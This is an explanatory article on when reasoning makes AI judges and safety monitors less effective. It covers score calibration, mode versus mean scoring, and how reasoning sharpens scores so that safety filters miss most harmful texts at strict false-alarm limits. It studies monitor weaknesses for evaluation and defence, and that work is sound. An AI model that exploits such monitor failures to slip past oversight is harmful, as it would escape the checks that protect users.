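# When extra reasoning makes AI evaluators and monitors judge worse

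## How an AI judge reaches a verdict, and what reasoning changes

Language models produce far more text than people can read, so developers use other language models to check it. A judge is an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. For example, an online shop's support assistant may answer thousands of questions a day about late parcels, while a judge checks whether each reply gives the order status, arrival date and tracking number. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers, lists this check among its examples. A monitor is an AI model that watches text or actions and flags anything harmful or unauthorised. The same shop might use one to read every incoming message and block requests for help committing card fraud before they reach the assistant.

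*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three forms of judge that are still in use. The model picks the better of two answers, grades a single answer, or grades with a reference solution. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. This made the method attractive, because human grading is slow and costly. A judge can also write out why it preferred one answer, whereas older scoring models gave only a number.

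### Why developers have judges reason first

The practice of having an AI judge reason before its verdict comes from work on problem solving. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that a large model solves many more multi-step problems if its prompt contains a few worked examples, which lead it to write out its own intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. On one set of mathematical word problems, this more than doubled the score of the largest models. The gain disappeared when the model gave its answer before its reasoning, so a justification written after a judge's verdict should do little to improve that verdict.

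Researchers applied chain of thought to judging within the year. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a way to train a chatbot using a model, instead of human raters, to label which of two replies is less harmful. In one version, that model thinks step by step before it chooses. Zheng and colleagues tried chain of thought because GPT-4, when grading mathematics, accepted wrong answers to elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately. It failed in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, but in only 6 when told to solve the problem first. Developers then began to train judges to reason before giving a verdict, as well as prompting them to do so. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, rewarding the judge whenever its reasoning ended in the correct verdict.

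Official guidance now recommends reasoning before the verdict as the default. OpenAI tells developers that "reasoning before scoring improves eval performance". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises developers in its documentation to have the grading model think first and then to discard the reasoning, and says this helps most with complex judgements. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) supports the advice. It found that small models from the open Qwen3 family were about ten percentage points more accurate with reasoning on, for less than twice the computation.

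Reasoning helps mainly with complex judgements, and this limit deserves more attention than it usually gets. Wei and colleagues found very small or negative gains from chain of thought on their easiest problems, which take a single step. Later work found that it helps mainly in mathematics and logic. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same judges with reasoning on and off. The large gains were in mathematics and coding, while verdicts on safety and factual knowledge improved little, and some got worse.

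### From the probability of a word to a flag

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Suppose a monitor has to answer "Safe" or "Unsafe". Its score for a message is the probability of the second word as a share of the two:

score = P(Unsafe) / (P(Unsafe) + P(Safe))

If "Unsafe" has a probability of 0.60 and "Safe" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the same formula for a judge that answers yes or no, adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict.

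With reasoning off, the developer reads this score immediately to get a fast verdict. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning's Razor* by adding the opening of an answer field to the end of the prompt and reading the probabilities of the next token. With reasoning on, the model first wrote its chain of thought, and then they added the same field. The judge, the question and the two verdict words stay the same, so any difference in the score comes from the chain of thought. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) distinguished the two settings by length, allowing 10 tokens for a quick verdict and up to 8,192 for a reasoned one. Which setting performed better depended on the kind of task.

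Taking a judge's verdict from its first token can mislead, because the model might otherwise have begun with something else. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked judges for a single character. On a benchmark of difficult answer pairs, three Qwen3 judges would have begun with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, even with their reasoning mode off. Forcing a verdict at that point mostly returned whichever answer came first. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the forced verdict reversed on about 90% of these pairs, compared with 47% when the judge could write before its verdict. Accuracy barely changed in most conditions, since the judges were close to guessing on these pairs either way. A comparison of reasoning on with reasoning off can still pick up some of this effect, so it helps to check how the researchers obtained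 the verdicts.

To turn scores into actions, the developer sets a threshold and flags every case that scores above it. The invented counts below describe a monitor that reads 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, so the base rate (the share of cases that are harmful) is 1%.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 990 | 8,910 |
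| 0.9 | 80 | 20 | 99 | 9,801 |

Recall, the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, is 95% at a threshold of 0.5 and 80% at 0.9. The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 10% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.9. Because harmful messages are so rare, even a modest false positive rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. At 0.5 the shop's staff receive 1,085 flags, and fewer than one in eleven is correct. At 0.9 they receive 179, and almost half are correct. If only one message in 10,000 were harmful, the 0.9 threshold would still produce about a hundred false alarms for each harmful message.

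False alarms also cause problems. Chegini and colleagues point out that a safety filter that flags 10% of harmless requests turns away many ordinary users, and that a detector of made-up answers that flags correct ones makes the system rewrite them, which adds expense and delay. Operators therefore often need a false positive rate below 1%. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of harmful cases a monitor catches when its threshold is set high enough that it flags at most 1% of harmless ones. The invented monitor catches 80% of harmful cases at that threshold.

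### Four things "worse" can mean

The claim that reasoning made a judge worse is ambiguous, and several disagreements in this literature come from researchers measuring different things.

Most papers report accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, usually at a threshold of 0.5. Accuracy is a sensible measure for a judge choosing the better of two answers, but it can be nearly useless for a monitor. The monitor in the table is right on 98.8% of messages at its stricter setting, while a monitor that never flagged anything would be right on 99%.

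A judge can also get worse at ranking harmful cases above harmless ones, which does not depend on where the threshold lies. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Accuracy can stay the same while ranking declines. If every score in the table were replaced by a yes or no at 0.5, no verdict would change, but all 1,085 flagged messages would be tied, and a reviewer with time for fifty of them could not tell which to read first. *Auditing the Judge* describes the bare verdict as a one-bit version of the score that loses most of the score's ranking information.

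Recall at a strict false positive rate depends only on the top of the ranking, so it can collapse even as other measures improve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the monitor now reasons first and gives a score of 0.999 to 96 of the harmful messages and 297 harmless ones, and 0.001 to all the rest. At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy rises from 90% to 97%, recall rises by one point, and the false positive rate falls from 10% to 3%. But the shop can tolerate only 99 false alarms, and any threshold low enough to flag the 96 harmful messages also flags the 297 harmless ones, because their scores are identical. Recall at 1% false positives therefore drops from 80% to zero. Real scores seldom tie this neatly, but Chegini and colleagues describe a milder form of the same mechanism, in which reasoning pushes scores towards the extremes and errors end up looking as certain as correct verdicts.

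Reasoning before a verdict can also make a judge falsely confident. A judge is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a score of 0.8, about 80% really are harmful. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reported that a chain of thought usually states which option it prefers, so the probabilities read off afterwards are close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. It clamped them to between 40% and 60% before training on them. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found the same problem in a fact-checking judge that had to fill in a reasoning field before its verdict field. Across 279 verdicts, the chosen word had a median probability of 1.000 and never less than 0.99998. The reasoning had already committed to a verdict, and the verdict word, in Xu's phrase, "transcribes that commitment rather than deciding it". The score then measures how plainly the reasoning stated its conclusion, and most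 of the information about how close the case was is lost. This sharpening of the probabilities need not reduce accuracy, but it does damage when someone relies on the score to decide which verdicts to check again.

### The judge's reasoning and the reasoning it reads

Besides any reasoning of its own, an AI judge often has a chain of thought to read from the model it is evaluating. In the experiments of Laddha and colleagues, the judge received a question, the correct solution and a "student" model's working, then gave either a quick or a reasoned verdict. "Reasoning on" and "reasoning off" refer only to what the judge writes. Likewise, a monitor can read pages of an agent's reasoning and still return a quick verdict. Showing a monitor the agent's reasoning gives it more evidence, whereas letting the monitor reason lets it work longer on the evidence it has. A result about one is a poor guide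 to the other.

Reading the answers can interfere with solving the problem, however. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, even when told to solve the problem before grading, often repeated the mistake in the answers it had just read. Failures fell to 3 in 20 when it solved the problem in a separate session, without seeing those answers, and was then given its own solution as a reference for grading.

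### Errors corrected and right verdicts spoiled

When a judge reasons, it changes some of its verdicts. A few changes correct an error and a few spoil a verdict that was right, and the effect on accuracy depends on how many verdicts there were of each kind to begin with. If a is the accuracy of the fast verdict, c the share of errors that reasoning corrects and s the share of right verdicts that it spoils, then

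accuracy after reasoning = a + c(1 − a) − sa

The same reasoning can lower a judge's accuracy on easy cases and raise it on hard ones. In an illustration with invented rates, reasoning corrects half of the judge's errors and spoils 3% of its right verdicts. On easy cases, where the fast verdict is right 97 times in 100, reasoning corrects an average of 1.5 of the three errors but spoils 2.9 of the 97 right verdicts, so accuracy falls to about 95.6%. On hard cases, where the fast verdict is right 60 times in 100, it corrects 20 of the 40 errors and spoils 1.8 of the 60 right verdicts, so accuracy rises to 78.2%.

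The break-even point is c/(c + s), or about 94.3% with these rates. Above that accuracy, reasoning spoils more verdicts than it corrects. The break-even point is sensitive to the smaller of the two rates. If reasoning spoiled only 1% of right verdicts, it would help up to an accuracy of 98%. An average can also hide the loss. In a test set with nine easy cases for every hard one, overall accuracy rises from 93.3% to 93.9%, although the judge becomes less accurate on the easy cases. That result would mislead a team whose own cases are almost all easy.

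Zhang and colleagues read through individual cases and found that some judges spoiled right verdicts by widening the question and bringing in irrelevant considerations. Reasoning was mostly redundant where the better answer was apparent at a glance, and it helped where the verdict required explicit checking, such as following a calculation line by line. They also found that reasoning has less room to improve larger models, which are already right more often without it. So a set of cases on the hard side of the break-even point for one model may be on the easy side for its successor. This assumes that reasoning corrects wrong verdicts and spoils right ones at the same rates in both models, which may not be true. A stronger model might spoil fewer right verdicts, but the few errors it still makes on an easy set could be ones that more reasoning would not correct.

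## Scoring texts on a nine-point scale

A judge that grades on a scale can assign probability to several scores. Asked for a whole number from 1 to 9, it might give 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%. Together, these probabilities are its judgment distribution. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested how best to turn this distribution into a verdict, and whether the judge should write an explanation first. Writing an explanation first usually made the verdicts less accurate, but how much less depended heavily on how the researchers read the score from the distribution.

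### Reading the mode or the mean

Most developers take the single score that the judge prints, which is normally the most probable one, the mode. The alternative is the mean, in which every score counts in proportion to its probability:

mean = Σ y · p(y), summed over the scores y

Suppose a judge assigns text A a 60% probability of scoring 7 and 40% of scoring 8, and text B a 70% probability of scoring 7 and 30% of scoring 6. If we score each text by its mode, both get 7 and tie. If we score by the mean, A gets 7.4 and B gets 6.7, so A wins. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues more generally that the mode discards information that the mean keeps, because two distributions can have the same mode but different means. Using the mean does assume that the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 8 to 9.

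Wang and colleagues used four judges: OpenAI's GPT-4o and three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which its developers had trained for grading. The judges scored paired replies from two collections. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety, mathematics and code, and from MT-Bench the researchers took the 1,132 comparisons on which the human raters were unanimous. Each judge scored the two replies either separately or in one prompt. A judge got one point for giving the better reply the higher score and half a point for a tie. With reasoning on, the researchers prompted the judge to write a short explanation before the score. They generated one explanation per case, always taking the most probable next token.

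The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. The accuracies below are percentages for RewardBench replies scored one at a time.

| Judge | Mode, reasoning on | Mode, reasoning off | Mean, reasoning on | Mean, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

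Dropping the explanation added 6.5 points on average when the researchers used the mean, but only 1.4 when they used the mode. For GPT-4o, the explanation appeared to help by about a point when looking only at the printed score, but to hurt by slightly more than half a point when using the mean.

With the mean as the score, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons, worse in nine and the same in one. The comparisons covered both ways of scoring and five test sets (the four parts of RewardBench, plus MT-Bench). The gains varied widely in size. Turning reasoning off raised Mistral's accuracy from 54.5% to 82.1% on ordinary chat, but Llama's only from 58.6% to 58.8% on the harder chat questions. When GPT-4o scored replies one at a time, it did better without reasoning in only two of five comparisons.

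The result for GPT-4o also depended on the scale. When it scored from 1 to 99, the mean did better with reasoning on (87.4% vs. 86.7% on RewardBench and 84.8% vs. 82.9% on MT-Bench). Llama still did better with reasoning off. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, likewise found that the best score range varied by judge and dataset, although using the whole distribution usually beat taking the most likely score. So the case against the explanation is strong for the three small judges and weak for GPT-4o.

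Some of the largest losses came in mathematics and code, where reasoning usually helps most. With the mean, Llama scored 70.2% on these tasks after explaining itself and 81.9% without explaining, while Prometheus scored 61.3% after explaining and 77.6% without. A likely reason is that Wang and colleagues asked the judge for a few words about the reply's quality and did not tell it to solve the problem or check each line. They tried only one wording per set-up, so their result for brief explanations may not apply to long, careful checking.

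### What the explanation removed

Ties account for nearly all of the accuracy gap between the mode and the mean. With reasoning off, Llama's modes tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the mean was higher for the better reply 69% of the time. With reasoning on, the modes tied on 27% of pairs, and the mean was higher for the better reply on 60% of those. On all other pairs, the mode and the mean were about equally accurate. Because a tie counts as half correct, using the mean should add roughly 0.35 × (69 − 50) = 6.7 percentage points with reasoning off and 0.27 × (60 − 50) = 2.7 with reasoning on. The actual gains were 7.1 and 3.1.

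Llama therefore showed many slight preferences when it scored texts without explaining first, and these were right more often than not. Its slight preferences were fewer and less accurate when it gave an explanation before the score. Explaining first also narrowed the score distributions on RewardBench, where the standard deviation fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the nine-point scale for GPT-4o and from 0.8 to 0.5 for Llama. Wang and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the judge committing to one line of reasoning.

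A wide spread of scores could just be noise. The accuracy on tied pairs is the best evidence that some of it was useful. MT-Bench provides weaker evidence, because the spread of GPT-4o's scores was slightly larger on pairs that divided the human raters. The rank correlation between spread and human disagreement was 0.24 with reasoning off and 0.21 with it on, so reasoning removed little of this signal.

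### An exception for small judges

The three small judges were more accurate with the explanation when they had to pick the better of two replies without scoring either. Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench when the researchers removed it. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts at once is harder for a model, so for a small one the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of spread. That is a plausible explanation for Llama's fall from 80.0% to 76.5%, but it cannot fully explain Prometheus's result, because guessing would score about 50%. The researchers fixed the opening of each open model's reply and then read a single token, and this procedure may have gone wrong with Prometheus.

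Having the judge score both replies in one prompt removed most of the problem. Prometheus then reached 80.9% on MT-Bench with reasoning off. Wang and colleagues point out that writing a score for each reply can serve as an intermediate step.

### One chain of thought out of many

A judge that reasons could have written many different chains of thought about the same text, and they need not all lead to the same verdict. Its overall probability for a verdict is an average over them:

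p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r), summed over the chains r

Here x is the prompt, including the text to be judged, r is one possible chain of thought, and y is a verdict. The first factor is the probability that the judge writes that chain, and the second is the probability of the verdict given that chain. A single run samples one chain and yields only the second factor.

Suppose a judge must classify a message as harmful or not, and ten reasoning chains are equally likely. The probability of "harmful" is 0.99 after three of them and 0.01 after the other seven. The average is (3 × 0.99 + 7 × 0.01) / 10, or about 0.30, which would be a reasonable score for a doubtful case. But any single run gives a score near 0 or 1. If the judge always takes the most probable next token, it will also tend to repeat the same chain, so running it again gives little sign that other chains lead to the opposite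 answer. Losing middling scores matters even more for a monitor that must keep false alarms rare.

In this example the total variance of the verdict is 0.212, of which 0.202 comes from differences between chains and only 0.010 from uncertainty remaining within a chain. A single run therefore shows about 5% of the variance. Wang and colleagues' experiment measured each spread after one explanation, which leaves out disagreement between the explanations the judge might have written. The shrinking spreads they found do not show that the judge's overall distribution became narrower.

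Averaging over sampled chains is an established way to estimate the left-hand side of the formula. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained small models to check solutions to mathematics problems by writing a chain and then answering "Yes" or "No". Their score was the average probability of "Yes" over 32 chains. For one solution with an algebra mistake, the chain they print ends in "No", but the average was 0.438. Fourteen chains near 1 and eighteen near 0 would give almost exactly this average. Another wrong solution averaged 0.2498, which matches eight chains out of 32 near 1 and the rest near 0. These averages suggest that the judge ends each chain with a probability of "Yes" near 0 or 1 and that its answer varies between chains, though two examples cannot show how common this pattern is.

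The formula still doesn't require the average over chains to equal the fast verdict, in which the judge gives its probabilities without any chain. If most chains make the same mistake, averaging more of them only gives a steadier estimate of a wrong score.

### Does averaging undo the harm?

If the only problem were that the score is read from a single chain of reasoning, a judge that averaged over several chains should do at least as well as it does with reasoning off. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and they list it as a limitation of their study.

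Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, came close to the test that is needed. They had the same version of GPT-4o score each text five times on a scale of 1 to 5, with and without a chain of thought before each score, and measured how well the average scores correlated with human scores. Reasoning barely changed the correlation when the prompt contained a scoring rubric and a reference answer (0.666 with reasoning, 0.664 without), but raised it from 0.422 to 0.487 when the prompt contained neither.

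This does not show that averaging undid any harm from reasoning. When each text got a single score, chosen by taking the most probable tokens, reasoning already made almost no difference with the full prompt (0.635 and 0.636) and helped considerably with the bare one (0.466 with reasoning, 0.378 without). Averaging then improved the judge without reasoning about as much as the judge with reasoning when they had the full prompt, and more when they had the bare one. GPT-4o had also lost the least from explanations in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so there was little harm to undo.

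The most relevant evidence for a small judge comes from *TRACT*, in which Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) trained an earlier version of Mistral-7B to grade texts from 1 to 5. Their training penalised the squared distance between the mean of the judge's score distribution and the correct score. A judge trained this way without a chain of thought reached an average correlation of 0.623 with the correct scores on four test sets, compared with 0.650 for one that wrote a chain of thought before the mean was taken. Most of that advantage came from one test set, again MT-Bench, where the correlation was 0.483 without the chain and 0.555 with it.

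The source of the reasoning chains mattered more than their presence. When Chiang and colleagues trained the judge on chains written by GPT-4 and then had it write its own, the correlation was 0.556, clearly below that of the judge that wrote none. Chains helped only after they retrained the judge on chains from a model like itself. Averaging over several sampled chains improved ordinary judges that printed a score, but did almost nothing for the one trained to give an accurate mean. Relying on a single chain therefore seems to do little harm to a small judge trained on the distribution of scores that follows the chain.

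Averaging helped more clearly in mathematics. The judges in *Generative Verifiers* picked correct solutions to school problems more often as the number of chains grew, and averaging two chains beat using a single chain built from the most probable tokens. The judges also did substantially better than versions trained to answer immediately.

Both accounts of the harm therefore have some support. Much of the small judges' loss in Wang and colleagues' experiment came from losing the spread, since the gap was much larger with the mean than with the mode. But they also lost between 1.7 and 2.6 points with the mode, which ignores the spread whether or not the judge has reasoned. Poor explanations could have caused that part of the loss, or chance could have, since the judges sampled only one explanation per text. Separating the two would require running an untrained small judge such as Llama-3.1-8B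 with a few dozen sampled explanations per text, averaging the resulting distributions, and comparing the mean with that of the verdict given without reasoning.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

GPT-4o and the three small judges date from 2024, but more recent models' scores still vary noticeably from one run to the next. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 10, with the models' separate reasoning modes switched off. The task was to give the best of four replies the highest score. Averaging eight runs raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% and Sonnet's from 72.3% to 82.7%, and averaging three gave most of the improvement. Lail and Markham work for a company that sells evaluation tools.

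Their scoring rule enlarges the gain from averaging because it counts every tie as an error, and averaging cut GPT-5.4's ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. If ties had counted as half correct, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the improvement would have been about two percentage points instead of ten. Lail and Markham's result shows that one chain is an unreliable sample, but they did not run the judges without the explanation, so it doesn't show whether the judges needed a chain at all. They also suggest that longer reasoning might make the runs agree more, which would provide some of the benefit of averaging.

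The distribution after reasoning can still contain useful information. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash analyse two attempts at a computing task and then score both. One run scored by the mean was about as accurate as sixteen averaged runs scored by the mode. In one example, the weaker attempt had skipped a check that the stronger one made. The judge regularly noted this but described it as minor. Over 100 runs on a five-point scale, its modes tied 88 times and favoured the stronger attempt 12 times. The means never tied, and favoured the stronger attempt 69 times and the weaker one 31 times. The preference remained in the probabilities, although sharpening had hidden it from anyone reading the printed scores. Some leading models do not give developers access to those probabilities, so repeated runs are the obvious substitute.

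Neither method helps much if a judge gives nearly everything the same high score. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10, and their scores bunched near 10. Scores from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models covered much of the scale.

Comparisons of newer judges with reasoning on and off show little sign of general harm. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) ran QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, both ways on 24 sets of cases in which AI agents had called software tools. Agreement with the correct labels changed by 0.11 percentage points on average and never by more than 0.3. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, the small Qwen3 judges did better with reasoning on, even when the researchers gave the non-reasoning versions extra help, including rubrics and pooling several answers. In *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with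 Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), reasoning judges picking the best of 8 solutions beat direct judges picking the best of 64 with the same total computation.

The way ties are scored can reverse such comparisons. In *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason at length, at first appeared more accurate than the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, by 78.0% to 74.1%. But GPT-4o-mini had often given both texts the same score, and each tie earned half a point. When ties earned no points, DeepSeek-R1 led by 68.0% to 65.4%.

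## Safety filters that must rarely raise a false alarm

If a judge comparing two replies loses its slight preference for the better one, it gets at most that comparison wrong. But if a safety filter confidently mistakes even a few harmless texts for harmful ones, keeping false alarms rare can require a threshold so high that the filter misses most harmful texts. In practice, limits on false alarms can be very strict. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes filters that Anthropic developed to block requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, with thresholds set to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations.

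### Higher accuracy, lower recall

Chegini and colleagues at Apple tested how reasoning affects a judge under such limits, using two tasks. In safety detection, which had nine test sets, the judge read a user's request or a chatbot's reply and answered "Safe" or "Unsafe". In hallucination detection, which had six, it read a question, a reference passage and an answer, and had to flag the answer if the passage did not support it.

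The judges came from three groups. Five were ordinary language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which reasoned only when the prompt asked for it. Three were reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1). These reason by default, so the researchers turned this off by starting the reply with an empty reasoning block. The third group had extra training for the task and included two Lynx models, built to detect hallucinations, and a Llama-3-8B that the researchers trained on safety cases with written reasoning. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) had assembled those cases for *GuardReasoner*, a safety filter that reasons before giving its verdict.

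The figures below are percentages, averaged over the test sets for each task.

| Task and judge | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Recall at 1% false positives, off | Recall at 1% false positives, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: Llama-3-8B, trained for the task | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| Safety: Llama-3-8B, untrained | 80.0 | 77.7 | 31.8 | 29.5 |
| Safety: Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
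| Safety: QwQ-32B | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| Safety: K2-Think | 81.7 | 82.4 | 39.8 | 16.1 |
| Safety: DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 81.9 | 80.2 | 39.9 | 22.3 |
| Hallucination: Lynx-8B | 71.9 | 83.0 | 46.5 | 35.4 |
| Hallucination: QwQ-32B | 81.4 | 85.8 | 51.8 | 39.2 |

Reasoning usually raised accuracy, but it lowered average recall at a 1% false-positive rate for every model in the study. In safety detection, the Llama model trained on written reasoning lost the most recall. At the same false-positive rate, that training had raised its recall without reasoning from 31.8% to 40.0%, but cut its recall with reasoning by more than half.

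Reasoning lowered QwQ-32B's recall with both prompts, but the size of the loss differed. When the prompt also asked the model to state its confidence, reasoning reduced recall from 30.6% to 16.8%, a much smaller drop than with the ordinary prompt in the table. A single figure for the loss would therefore be misleading.

In hallucination detection, reasoning generally improved the overall ranking and damaged only the top of it, but in safety detection it usually made the whole ranking worse. With reasoning on, Lynx-8B's AUROC for hallucinations rose from 0.843 to 0.876, and at 5% false positives it caught slightly more of them (60.5% vs. 59.0%). The trained Llama's AUROC for harmful texts fell from 0.884 to 0.855. It caught only 46.0% of them with reasoning on, compared with 62.6% with it off, at 5% false positives, and 3.7% compared with 19.8% at 0.1%. One plausible reason is that comparing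 an answer with a passage takes several steps, whereas a harmful request is often recognisable at once.

### How a harmless text comes to look certainly harmful

To see where the confident errors came from, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the chain of thought after each token and read the score. In one example, the untrained Llama-3-8B initially gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe, but this rose to 99% by the end of the chain. The average score of all the harmless texts that the judge ended up flagging also rose steadily as it reasoned.

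That average may mislead because it covers only texts that the judge had flagged. Every score therefore had to finish above 50%, and texts whose scores fell during the reasoning were left out. Reasoning removed many of this model's false alarms. With reasoning off, it flagged 1,095 harmless safety texts. Reasoning cleared 705 of these and added 63 new ones, leaving 453. The problem for a strict filter is the judge's certainty about the false alarms that remained.

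Reasoning sharpened the scores, as described in the previous section, so most were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong ones. With reasoning off, errors more often had scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where a higher threshold would exclude them. With reasoning on, the trained Llama flagged 15.3% of harmless texts at a threshold of 0.5. To reduce that to 1%, an operator would have to raise the threshold enough to remove about fourteen of every fifteen false alarms, but most of those false alarms had scores close to those of the harmful texts.

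The most extreme example is XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution. With reasoning on, the trained Llama caught 97.4% of the harmful replies in this set at a threshold of 0.5, but none when false alarms were limited to 1%. With reasoning off, it caught 78.2% at that limit. The set contains only 446 replies, so the limit allows at most four false alarms, and a handful of harmless replies with top scores is enough to reduce recall to zero. Averages over the nine safety sets, which contain about 14,500 texts in total, are more reliable than a result from one set this small.

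Wrong labels could also account for some of the loss. Liu and colleagues had three people re-label cases that GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong, which raised its F1 score (a combination of recall and the share of flags that are correct) on harmful requests from 81.1% to 89.9%. The increase probably overstates the problem, because the annotators saw the model's explanations and reviewed only its apparent errors. But if just 1% of the texts labelled harmless are really harmful, a judge that confidently flags them will use up its whole allowance of false alarms on correct flags. Wrong labels penalise fast verdicts too, though they may do more damage when the scores are bunched at the top. Repeating the Apple comparison on carefully re-labelled texts would show how much of the gap remains.

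### An exception in hallucination detection

On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19 research, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning on and 26.6% with it off, when false positives were limited to 1%. Reasoning helped because the model then wrongly flagged only 2.4% of supported answers at a threshold of 0.5, so the operator had to exclude only a few confident errors to meet the limit. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, the model with reasoning on flagged 27.6% of supported answers at the same threshold, and reasoning cut the share of hallucinations it caught at the 1% limit from 54.0% to 23.6%.

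K2-Think, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 and the two largest ordinary models also did better on CovidQA with reasoning on. The specially trained Lynx models did not, although Lynx-8B wrongly flagged only 4.2% of supported answers.

This suggests a simple check, which is to measure a filter's false positive rate on harmless cases with reasoning on and a threshold of 0.5. If the rate is already close to the limit, sharpened scores do little harm. If it is ten times the limit, raising the threshold will probably remove many correct flags along with the false ones. The check is only a rough guide, because the filter may do even worse without reasoning. QwQ-32B wrongly flagged 12.4% of supported answers on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances, but its recall at the strict limit was still higher with reasoning on (15.8%) than off (10.2%).

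### Three attempts at a remedy

One possible remedy is to ignore token probabilities and ask the judge how confident it is. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B give a number from 0 to 100 with each safety verdict, then used that number as the score. With reasoning off, this score's recall at 1% false positives was 10.0%, compared with 30.6% for the token-probability score from the same prompt. Its recall was zero on five of the nine test sets. The two scores ranked texts similarly overall, but the stated confidence took only a few distinct values, so many texts tied and no threshold could separate them.

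Reasoning raised the result for stated confidence to 15.5% and lowered the result for token scores to 16.8%, nearly eliminating the advantage of token scores. A developer without access to token probabilities therefore loses little by asking a reasoning judge to state its confidence as a number, but cannot match the token score of a judge that answers without reasoning.

The researchers also tried telling the judge to answer "Unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. With reasoning on, this raised recall at the strict limit on ToxicChat, a set of messages from real chatbot users, from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Fast verdicts gained much less from the instruction but remained better overall. The instruction is easy to add, so it is worth trying for a team that needs written reasoning.

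Averaging the scores from the two settings worked better in hallucination detection. On CovidQA, the average of QwQ-32B's fast and reasoned scores gave 79.2% recall at 1% false positives, more than either score alone. To see why this can work, let f be the fast score and r the reasoned one:

combined score = (f + r) / 2

If the reasoned score r is always close to 0 or 1, every text that the judge flags after reasoning gets a combined score near or above 0.5, and the fast score decides the order within that group. For example, a harmless text and a harmful one might both get a reasoned score of 0.99, with fast scores of 0.30 and 0.80. Their combined scores are 0.645 and 0.895, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. The method is less useful when the judge wrongly clears a harmful text after reasoning. If the harmful text's reasoned score were 0.01, its combined score would be 0.405, below that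 of the harmless text.

In safety detection, averaging offered little benefit over the fast verdict. Across the five ordinary models, it changed recall at the strict limit by between −3.1 and +1.3 percentage points compared with reasoning off. Averaging also requires a full chain of thought for every text. The two-stage checks in a later section use less computation because they reason only about texts that a fast check has flagged.

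### Training the same model with and without reasoning

One objection to the Apple experiment is that the trained Llama had learned from examples that contained reasoning, so it had not been trained to work with the reasoning switched off. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, avoided this problem by training separate versions of the same model, one to write a chain of thought and then the verdict, and the other to write only the verdict. Both used the 127,465 examples from GuardReasoner and the same training schedule, and Na repeated each run three times.

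Na compared the versions by F1 score, the most common measure for safety filters. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and F1 combines it with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

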